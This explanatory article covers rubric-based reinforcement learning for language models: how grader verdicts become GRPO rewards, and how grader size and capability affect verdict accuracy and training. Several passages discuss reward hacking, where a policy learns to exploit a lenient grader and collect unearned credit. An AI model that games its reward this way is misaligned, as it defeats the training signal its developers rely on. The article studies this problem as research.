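# How the size and capability of the grader model affect rubric rewards

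## How a grader's verdicts become a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model, the policy, on tasks that have no single checkable answer. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by another language model. The policy writes responses to the prompt, and a second model, the grader, decides which criteria each response meets. A decision on one criterion for one response is called a verdict, and the sum of the verdicts is the reward.

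Rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. That works well for mathematics and code, but a question about a patient's treatment has no such test. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for questions of this kind. They point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric reward with one criterion of weight 1.

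A language model grading a page of medical advice makes many more mistakes than a program comparing two numbers. Graders range from models with under a billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a network) to the most capable commercial systems. One medical training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) made five passes over 12,519 prompts with 16 responses to each, so the grader had to score about a million responses. At that volume, a small grader is tempting because it is cheaper to run. Whether it produces a worse policy depends on how its mistakes affect the reward.

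### One training step

One prompt in the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues describes a 50-year-old man of 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose). Safe practice is to give only about 150 at first, because overcorrection is itself harmful. The rubric has seven criteria:

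- applies the correct formula (weight 5)
- recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (5)
- explains why the first correction is only partial (4)
- shows the calculation, then notes the adjusted dose (3)
- uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately (3)
- interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidity (2)
- does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection (−1)

The policy now samples a group of responses to this prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. Both teams used groups of 16 in their experiments. The grader then receives the prompt, one response and the rubric. In the template that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the grader judges all the criteria in one call and writes a short explanation before each true-or-false verdict. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if every part is present, but a list that begins with "such as" needs only one of its examples.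 With seven criteria for this prompt, the 16 responses receive 16 × 7 = 112 verdicts.

For a criterion with a negative weight, the grader still reports whether the description holds, and the formula takes care of the sign. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ for the verdict, 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

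The reward is the summed weight of the good properties the response has and the bad properties it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the properties in the rubric. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 23, ignoring signs. A response that does everything except interpret the base deficit earns 21/23, or 0.91. One that uses the right formula and the right patient data but recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning earns 8/23, or 0.35. It gets nothing for showing its calculation, since that criterion also requires the adjusted dose. A grader that overlooked that requirement would raise the reward to 0.48.

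Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the rubric reward in general as a weighted sum of criterion scores, but methods differ, mostly in how they handle bad properties. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with four categories (essential 1.0, important 0.7, optional 0.3, pitfall 0.9) and rephrased pitfalls as things the response avoids, so that every weight is positive. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which applies rubrics to questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from all the positive criteria, so a single wrong verdict on a pitfall can remove nearly all of the response's reward.

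Gunjal and colleagues also tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This method produced their best policies overall, but it leaves no separate verdicts to check, so most research on grader errors concerns the explicit sum.

The last part of the step changes the policy. Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compares each response with the others in its group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ as

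$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two further terms hold it back: a clip on how much weight a change in probability can carry, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response shares the same advantage. The policy therefore gets no information about which sentence earned the credit.

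Some grader errors are harmless because the advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. If all 16 responses fail a criterion and the grader credits all 16, every reward rises by the same amount and the subtraction removes the increase. If all 16 get the same reward, rightly or wrongly, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

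### When one wrong verdict reverses the update

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. Response A meets criteria 1 and 3, so its true reward is 0.7. Response B meets criteria 2 and 3, so its true reward is 0.5. If these are the only two responses in the group, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A then has an advantage of +1 and B has an advantage of −1, so the policy moves towards A.

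Now suppose a weak grader wrongly credits B with criterion 1. B's reward becomes 1.0, the mean becomes 0.85 and the standard deviation becomes 0.15. The advantages swap, and the policy moves towards the worse response, including whatever wording misled the grader.

That grader got five of its six verdicts right. So would a grader that made any other single mistake on these two responses, but the consequences differ a good deal:

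| The one wrong verdict | Reward of A | Reward of B | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |
| Grader credits B with criterion 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | B |
| Grader refuses A criterion 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Grader refuses A criterion 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| Grader credits A with criterion 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Grader refuses B criterion 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | A |
| Grader refuses B criterion 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |

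Six graders, each 83% accurate, produce three correct updates, two reversed ones and one empty one. A grader that errs consistently can also reverse the update. If it credits criterion 1 to every response, B gets credit that only A earned, so A loses its lead on that criterion and B wins.

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies grading errors when the responses are nearly equal. Suppose 16 responses all deserve the same reward, but the grader credits one of them with a criterion it does not meet. That response gets an advantage of √15, about 3.9, and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. The criterion's weight makes no difference, because a smaller error also makes the standard deviation smaller. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the general problem a difficulty bias, because the division changes how much each question counts in training. It proposes dropping the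 division, which would make the effect of a wrong verdict proportional to the criterion's weight again. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), questions on which only a few responses succeed would then count for less, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

A few researchers measure the ordering of responses directly. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests how many of the orderings within a group stay the same when the grader grades the responses again or when the experimenters corrupt some verdicts. At every level of corruption tested, the plain weighted sum preserved fewer orderings than a reward that also accounts for how well each criterion separates good responses from bad ones.

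### What makes a grader "bigger" or "stronger"

Papers compare "small" and "large" graders, or "weak" and "strong" ones, as if these were single scales. At least five different things can vary.

The simplest measure of a model's size is its total number of parameters, which determines how much memory it needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, so the total is a poor guide to computation. The computation per token depends mostly on the active parameters, the ones that token uses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active.

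A grader's generation also matters, since a newer model can outperform an older, larger one. To choose a grader for its experiments, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five candidates with the majority view of three frontier models on five kinds of judgement. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best average correlation (0.714), narrowly ahead of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (0.696), an earlier model with more than three times as many total and active parameters. The sample was 40 responses, and the larger model was slightly ahead on rubric verdicts alone. This is thin evidence that the newer model is the better grader, but it is enough to show that parameter count cannot simply be used as a measure of capability.

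The same grader can also give its verdict at once, write a sentence of explanation first, or work through the response at length before deciding. Each option uses more computation than the last without adding parameters. Two papers that use the same grader with different prompts may therefore be testing different things.

The fifth is the price of access through an API, the paid interface to a company's model. Outsiders often have only this to go on, because the developers of most proprietary graders do not disclose parameter counts. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one. OpenAI made both but published the size of only the second. Their candidates also included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which are from the same generation and differ in price, but whose sizes are not public. Comparisons like these are about capability or price.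 Gunjal and colleagues tested size more cleanly by training policies with Qwen graders of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, though they also included GPT-4o-mini.

### Accurate verdicts and good policies

Research on graders answers two questions that are easy to run together: how accurate the verdicts are, and how good a policy they train.

To measure agreement, researchers compare the grader's verdicts on a fixed set of responses with those of a reference, either human experts or a panel of frontier models. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match. A false positive is a criterion that the grader marks as met but the reference marks as unmet, and a false negative is the reverse. Papers calculate the rates of these errors differently. Mahmoud and colleagues report them as shares of all verdicts, so agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%. The usual false-positive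 rate is higher because it divides by only the criteria that the reference marks as unmet.

Agreement flatters a grader when one answer dominates. Suppose that 80 of 100 criteria are truly met and a useless grader marks everything as met. Its agreement is 80%. Three other measures expose it:

- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones. Here that is the mean of 100% and 0%, or 50%, the same as guessing.
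- Macro-F1 starts from the F1 score, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts correct verdicts of "met" and $FP$ and $FN$ are the two kinds of error. A second F1 score treats "not met" as the class of interest, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. The useless grader gets 0.89 and 0, so 0.44.
- Cohen's kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "met". In this case both are 0.8 and kappa is 0.

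Medical benchmarks tend to use macro-F1. *LiveMedBench* (2026) and *ClinConsensus* (2026) both do so because the numbers of met and unmet criteria can be very unequal. The choice of metric changes the score even for a good grader. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared one grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 verdicts and found an accuracy of 0.945, a macro-F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861. A grader with a kappa of 0.86 in one paper may therefore be better than a grader with 90% agreement in another.

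All of these scores depend on the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues say their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger reference but not ground truth, and its members reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.80 against human experts.

Answering the second question requires training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each of their two graders in medicine and in science, keeping every other setting the same, and had the panel score the results. Each run used 16 high-end processors for about a day and a half, which was too much computation for them to repeat any run with a different random seed. This helps explain why studies measure graders' verdicts far more often than the policies trained on them.

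The first answer is not enough to infer the second. The six graders in the table above show why, and there are two further reasons. First, accuracy tests typically use responses from an untrained policy, but training changes the responses the grader has to read. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the share of physician-written criteria that a lighter grader credited and a stronger one rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after it. Second, the rubric may leave out something important, such as a penalty for padding, and then even perfect verdicts reward the wrong thing.

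The measured result of a training run also depends on which model scores it. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both to train their main policies and to score them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. If GPT-4o-mini is too lenient on some kind of criterion, the policy can learn to exploit that leniency, which will appear as improvement in the final score.

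## Verdict accuracy from small to frontier graders

Tests of grader accuracy on fixed responses now cover models from 0.6 billion parameters to the frontier, but no single test covers the whole range. The source of the reference verdicts also changes across that range, from one commercial model to a panel of commercial models to human experts, so a high score means something different depending on the source.

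### Graders below 10 billion parameters

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models as graders, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All four are from the same generation and received the same prompt, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. Each model read a question, a response and one criterion, then wrote Yes or No. GPT-4o, a commercial model, supplied the reference verdicts.

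The team built two datasets. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with two strict criteria worth 3 points each and four softer ones, such as clarity, worth 1 point each. Every question comes with four responses of deliberately unequal quality, including one that earns all 10 points and one that earns at most 3. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions from the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, with 6 to 11 criteria each. Its responses are the reference answers from that dataset and one Qwen3-4B answer per question. The scores below come from held-out test questions, 521 in PointRubric and 300 in RaR-Science-Static.

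| Grader | PointRubric (weighted accuracy) | RaR-Science-Static (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Always answering Yes | about 0.64 | about 0.39 |

The bottom row is calculated from other figures in the paper. On PointRubric, a grader that always answers Yes has a weighted accuracy equal to the average score of the responses, about 6.4 out of 10. In science, the published error rates imply that about 37% of the criteria are unmet, so the same grader would be right 63% of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 0.39.

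Accuracy rises with grader size on both datasets, and on PointRubric the 95% confidence intervals of neighbouring sizes do not overlap. But the two smallest graders are less accurate on PointRubric than a baseline that always answers Yes, and barely more accurate than it on the science dataset. The 4B model is the smallest to beat this baseline easily on PointRubric. On the science dataset, even the 8B model's accuracy is closer to the baseline than to full agreement with GPT-4o.

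Small graders score low partly because they have trouble writing down their verdicts. Xie and colleagues count any output they cannot parse as invalid. They also tried skipping the written answer and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. On PointRubric, this raised the 0.6B grader's score from 0.370 to 0.582 and the 1.7B grader's from 0.518 to 0.766. In science, it barely changed the 1.7B grader's score (0.449) but raised the 4B grader's from 0.496 to 0.738. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations does better still. The table therefore understates how much these models can detect in a response, though it fairly reflects how they perform when simply prompted for a verdict.

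The 1.7B grader erred mostly by crediting criteria that responses did not meet. Of its 4,518 science verdicts, 33.7% were false positives and 4.2% were false negatives. Together with the macro-F1, these figures imply that it caught only about one in ten unmet criteria. For example, one question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the full response is "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion." One criterion requires the response to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The response doesn't explain this, but the grader credited it because it was on the right topic.

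GPT-4o's verdicts are themselves only a model's judgments. A member of the research team labelled 600 PointRubric verdicts without seeing GPT-4o's, and the two agreed on 90.9% by weight, with most of the disagreement on the softer criteria. The 8B grader, at 0.888, therefore matches GPT-4o almost as closely as the human labeller did, which leaves PointRubric little room to show that another grader is better. The dataset's design also favours agreement, because GPT-4o wrote most of the responses and the team kept a question only if GPT-4o gave full marks to the response meant to earn them and low marks to the one meant to fail.

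### From 20 billion parameters to the frontier

Mahmoud and colleagues tested seven candidate graders before choosing which to use in their training runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy they were about to train, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Each candidate graded the answers, and the team compared its verdicts with the majority vote of the frontier panel. Figures are percentages of all verdicts.

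| Grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
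| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

On a medical rubric of ten criteria, GPT-OSS-120B gets about 0.8 verdicts wrong on average and GPT-4o-mini about 1.7. If errors occurred at random, GPT-OSS-120B would grade the whole rubric correctly 44% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 15% of the time. Rubrics in this collection are longer, averaging about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts. At that length, GPT-OSS-120B would be expected to get about 2 verdicts wrong, GPT-4o-mini about 4.4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 10.

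Most criteria in this test were probably unmet, which makes the errors worse than the error columns suggest. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained policy satisfies only 27.6% of the criteria that require something to be present, and these carry about 90% of the weight. If roughly 70% of the medical criteria were unmet here too, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked about one in seven of the unmet criteria as met, and Qwen3-30B-A3B more than half. On that assumption, a grader that answered No to everything would have agreed with the panel more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

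Graders with similar agreement rates can also differ in leniency. GPT-5-mini agrees with the medical panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does, but it gives unearned credit in 7.7% of verdicts, compared with 5.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Someone worried about a policy learning to collect unearned credit might reasonably prefer GPT-OSS-20B despite its lower agreement.

The weaker graders' scores depend on the subject. GPT-4o-mini scores seven points lower in science than in medicine, and GPT-5-nano scores nearly five points lower, almost entirely because they produce more false positives in science. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B score about the same in both subjects.

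Parameter count is a poor predictor of how graders rank in accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B has a third fewer parameters than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its agreement rate with the medical panel is 28 points higher. Nearly all of the Qwen model's errors are false positives, and so were most of the errors made by a 1.7B model from the same generation in the test by Xie and colleagues. Leniency may therefore be more a trait of that generation of Qwen models than a result of their size.

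The grader test by Ryu and colleagues fits that reading. Its reference was the majority view of three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. These are the correlations for rubric verdicts alone:

| Grader | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.719 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.606 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.591 |

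Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is close to Qwen3-30B-A3B in both total and active parameters and about a year newer. The older model trailed GPT-OSS-120B by 30 points of agreement in medicine, but the newer one is ahead of it. The two tests use different measures and references, and 40 responses are too few to rank the top graders reliably. However, sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

The two GPT-OSS models show the effect of size more clearly, since they come from the same release. The 120B model has six times as many parameters as the 20B model. Its agreement was 1.7 points higher in medicine and 1.3 points higher in science on the test by Mahmoud and colleagues, and its correlation was 0.015 higher on the test by Ryu and colleagues. The gap was much wider on another task in the Ryu test, which had the graders judge whether individual sentences of a response were factually correct.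 On that task, the 20B model's correlation with the reference was 0.350 and the 120B model's was 0.677. The extra parameters seem to help much more when a grader has to supply the knowledge itself to check facts than when it applies a typical rubric criterion, which tells it what to look for.

### When human experts supply the labels

All the figures so far measure how closely one model agrees with others. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked their panel and their two training graders against medical and science experts, who labelled about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, and the scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

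| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

GPT-4o-mini is still clearly last, 3.9 points behind GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and 5.6 behind in science. The graders above it are nearly tied. GPT-OSS-120B scores higher than GPT-5.4, one of the models that had served as the standard for judging it. With 3,200 labels, sampling error would be roughly 0.7 points if every label were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because about 32 labels come from each prompt. The order of the top four could easily change with another set of prompts.

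These four models may be about equally good at grading, or the experts' labels may be unable to separate them because experts disagree with one another. The clearest evidence of this disagreement comes from HealthBench, where several physicians graded many of the same responses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, as the benchmark's grader, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

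A little algebra shows what this does to a measured score. Suppose every criterion has a right answer. A physician gets it wrong with probability $h$ and a grader with probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)(1-h) + eh = (1-h) - e(1-2h)$$

If each physician independently gives the wrong verdict with probability $h$, two physicians disagree with probability $2h(1-h)$. Assuming two physicians graded every case, a disagreement rate of 22.5% gives $h \approx 0.13$. A perfect grader would then agree with a physician 87% of the time. Measuring graders against physician verdicts also shrinks the differences between them by a factor of $1-2h \approx 0.74$, so a true ten-point gap in accuracy would appear as 7.4 points.

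The limit is tighter if some criteria have no right answer. Physicians agree with each other 77.5% of the time. Suppose they are unanimous on most criteria and split evenly on the rest. Two physicians then disagree on half of the contested criteria, so 45% of all criteria must be contested to produce the 22.5% disagreement. On these, the grader matches a given physician half the time, however capable it is. Its agreement therefore cannot exceed 77.5%, and it can raise its score only by improving on the other 55% of criteria.

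Physicians' disagreements probably include both careless mistakes and real differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in 60,896 individual verdicts by source. The physician explained 2.4% of it, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. This rules out a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians as the main cause, but it doesn't separate careless mistakes from hard cases, because both would be part of the remaining 81.8%.

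Two further results suggest that physicians disagree partly because some cases are hard. They split most often on middling responses, but response quality was measured from the same verdicts, which would produce some of that pattern by itself. Stronger evidence comes from labels that other physicians had given the prompts in a separate exercise. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on what a response should say to a patient who left out relevant facts than on whether it handled an open medical question well. Even so, missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and no other factor tested, including medical specialty and the wording of the criterion, predicted splits well.

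Physicians can disagree about verdicts even when they approve of the rubric. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. A specialist checked every criterion, mostly keeping the wording a language model had drafted. Two other physicians reviewed the criteria and independently judged whether a model's response met them. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, but they agreed on only 75.6% of the 911 judgments they both made, with a kappa of 0.51. A grader that exactly copied one of these physicians would therefore agree with the other only about three-quarters of the time. The team resolved the disagreements in a joint review to create a single set of labels for checking its automated grader, but the labels for contested criteria depend on who took part in that review.

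Pooling labels helps most when the disagreements are accidental errors. In the version of the model where every criterion has a right answer, the majority vote of three physicians is wrong only about 5% of the time, so a perfect grader could reach 95% accuracy. If 45% of the criteria were evenly contested, a vote would barely help. Zhao and colleagues measured a grader's accuracy at 0.945 against the majority vote of three physicians, so the physicians in that study cannot have been split on close to 45% of the criteria. The highest accuracy a grader can reach therefore differs from one dataset to another.

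### Above the level of GPT-OSS-120B

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of four recent graders with those of experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. It tests each grader with both the paper's own prompt and ProfBench's original prompt.

| Grader | Kappa, Rubricon prompt | Kappa, ProfBench prompt |
|---|---|---|
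| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.533 |

GPT-5 mini, which the team chose partly for its low cost, matches the best of the four models on one prompt and ranks third on the other. Changing the prompt moved its kappa by 0.032, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models on the Rubricon prompt. Run-to-run variation doesn't explain its result, since it repeated its own verdict on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs.

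The task is hard enough to separate good graders from bad ones. Tkachenko and colleagues also had people without professional expertise regrade 367 of the criteria. These non-experts had a kappa of 0.281 with the experts, against 0.455 for GPT-5 mini on the same criteria. Knowledge of the field therefore matters to the verdicts. These four models may all have enough of it for ProfBench, or the experts' own inconsistency may hide differences between them.

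Stronger graders continue to score higher when measured against a panel of frontier models. GPT-5 beats GPT-OSS-120B by half a point in medicine and by nearly one in science, and the panel's members agree with each other on 95% to 97% of verdicts. But a grader can also agree with the panel because it makes the same mistakes. If the panel reads a certain kind of criterion too strictly, a grader that does the same gains agreement without being right more often. GPT-5 comes from the same developer and model family as GPT-5.4, one of the panel's three voters, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel and the graders they tested may fail in the same ways. When compared with the experts' labels, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-OSS-120B, despite being on the panel.

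Graders that perform similarly on these measures can still give very different rewards. In a later experiment, Tkachenko and colleagues had three graders score the same saved responses from a trained policy against HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave an average score of 0.739, GPT-5 mini 0.675 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.571. The policy had been trained with Flash-Lite as its grader, so it may have learned to get extra credit from Flash-Lite, but that does not explain the 0.104 gap between the other two. At least one of those two must be too lenient or too strict, but we can't tell which without physicians' verdicts on the same responses.

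The case for a more capable grader is therefore strongest at the low end of the range. Moving up from the smallest Qwen3 models brings large gains on both datasets, and moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B improves agreement with both the frontier panel and human experts. Beyond GPT-OSS-120B, agreement with the panel rises by a point or less, and no further rise in agreement with experts is detectable in these samples. More capable graders may still make fewer mistakes, but detecting this would require a set of criteria on which several experts independently agree, large enough to measure differences of less than a point.

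## Which criteria need a stronger grader

Grader accuracy varies widely between criteria, which an average doesn't show. To decide whether a response recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, the grader only has to find one sentence. Other criteria require it to combine evidence from many places, such as checking that every claim in a long report has a citation. Some require knowledge of the subject, because the response must give a correct explanation that the criterion doesn't include. Nearly all require attention to the exact wording. For example, a response meets the bicarbonate criterion only if it gives both the calculation and the adjusted dose.

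Small graders come close to frontier models when the evidence is in one place, but fall well behind when it is scattered through a long record. They also struggle with exact checks such as counting letters, but a program can do those instead.

### Evidence scattered through long outputs

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 graders on the work of AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 instances, each with an output, one criterion and a human label. The outputs are 1,615 research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 coding trajectories, averaging 49,400 tokens. A coding trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a software project, including failed attempts and repairs.

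Two groups of annotators independently labelled every instance in RuVerBench and agreed on 90.4%. The team then rechecked each disagreement to settle the final label. HealthBench's physicians agreed much less often, so RuVerBench can separate good graders more clearly. But its criteria are cleaner than those in many training rubrics, because the team removed any that were ambiguous or combined several independent conditions.

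The scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain. Guessing gives 50.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 89.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
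| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B is 6.6 points behind the best grader on reports, a gap that a team training a policy to write reports might accept. On coding trajectories it is 17.8 points behind, and its balanced error rate is 28%, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4.

The human figures average the two annotator groups, and they are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from the same groups' verdicts. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored between the hired annotators (94.8) and the internal group (86.2).

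Extra parameters account for little of the gap between small graders and the best ones. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 9 to 122 billion parameters adds 1.2 points on reports and 3.4 on coding. Only 145 of the coding criteria are unmet, and accuracy on them makes up half of the balanced accuracy, so sampling error is roughly 2 points for a grader at this level. Noise could explain most of the 3.4-point gain but not the 17.8-point gap. The frontier models may be larger, but they also differ in training and could write more before answering. GPT-5.4 had a limit of 128,000 tokens, the Qwen3.5 models 64,000 and the GPT-OSS models 16,000.

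The categories show where the weaker graders lose points. The third column averages the five graders with the best overall scores in each domain.

| Category | What the criteria concern | Five best graders | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | structure and presentation | 94.5 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Reports: numbers | counts, dates, numerical limits | 92.1 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
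| Reports: logic | reasoning, causes, implicit conditions | 91.3 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Reports: facts | claims, evidence, coverage | 91.5 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 86.3 |
| Coding: task | the requested change | 84.4 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 71.5 |
| Coding: planning | progress through the steps | 85.3 | 83.3 | 80.1 | 74.0 |
| Coding: tools | tool calls and their results | 86.8 | 64.7 | 59.2 | 74.0 |
| Coding: rules | safety, system and project rules | 86.7 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 66.8 |

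On reports, the 9B grader is within 3 points of the leaders on format and numbers, but 7.4 points behind on logic and 5.2 behind on facts. A grader can usually check a heading or a date in one place, but to judge a chain of reasoning it has to follow the chain through the report and notice any missing link. Logic can be hard for frontier models too. GPT-5.4 scores 86.4 on it, only 2.5 points above the 9B grader.

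On coding trajectories, the largest gaps are on the criteria for tools and rules. A rule may apply to the whole session, so the grader has to check that the agent never broke it in 49,400 tokens of messages and tool calls. GPT-OSS-20B scores 80.0 on whether the agent did the task but only 59.2 on whether it used its tools properly. Single scores in this part of the table can easily be off by 4 points or more. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest grader overall, scores 72.0 on tools, higher than Qwen3.5-27B, but it is hard to believe that it judges tool use better. The low tools and rules scores across several mid-sized graders are better evidence than any single score.

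Length is probably one reason why coding is harder, but RuVerBench can't isolate it, because the two domains also have different kinds of criteria.

Criteria can also be harder to grade when several share a call. The scores above come from calls with one criterion each, but rubric training often puts the whole rubric in one call, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria in a call, all six graders they tested lost accuracy on coding trajectories, often by 10 points or more. On reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. A grader seems to search a long record less thoroughly for each criterion when it has to judge several at once.

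### Holding to the wording

Even frontier graders make mistakes about what a criterion requires. In one RuVerBench case, an agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal passwords or to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses and cites the rule by name. This fails the criterion, which requires the agent not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the grader marks the criterion as met because the agent kept the key secret.

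Peng and colleagues read the frontier graders' errors and found two main types. The graders either credit a criterion when the response satisfies only part of it, which a policy can learn to exploit, or add a requirement that the criterion does not contain.

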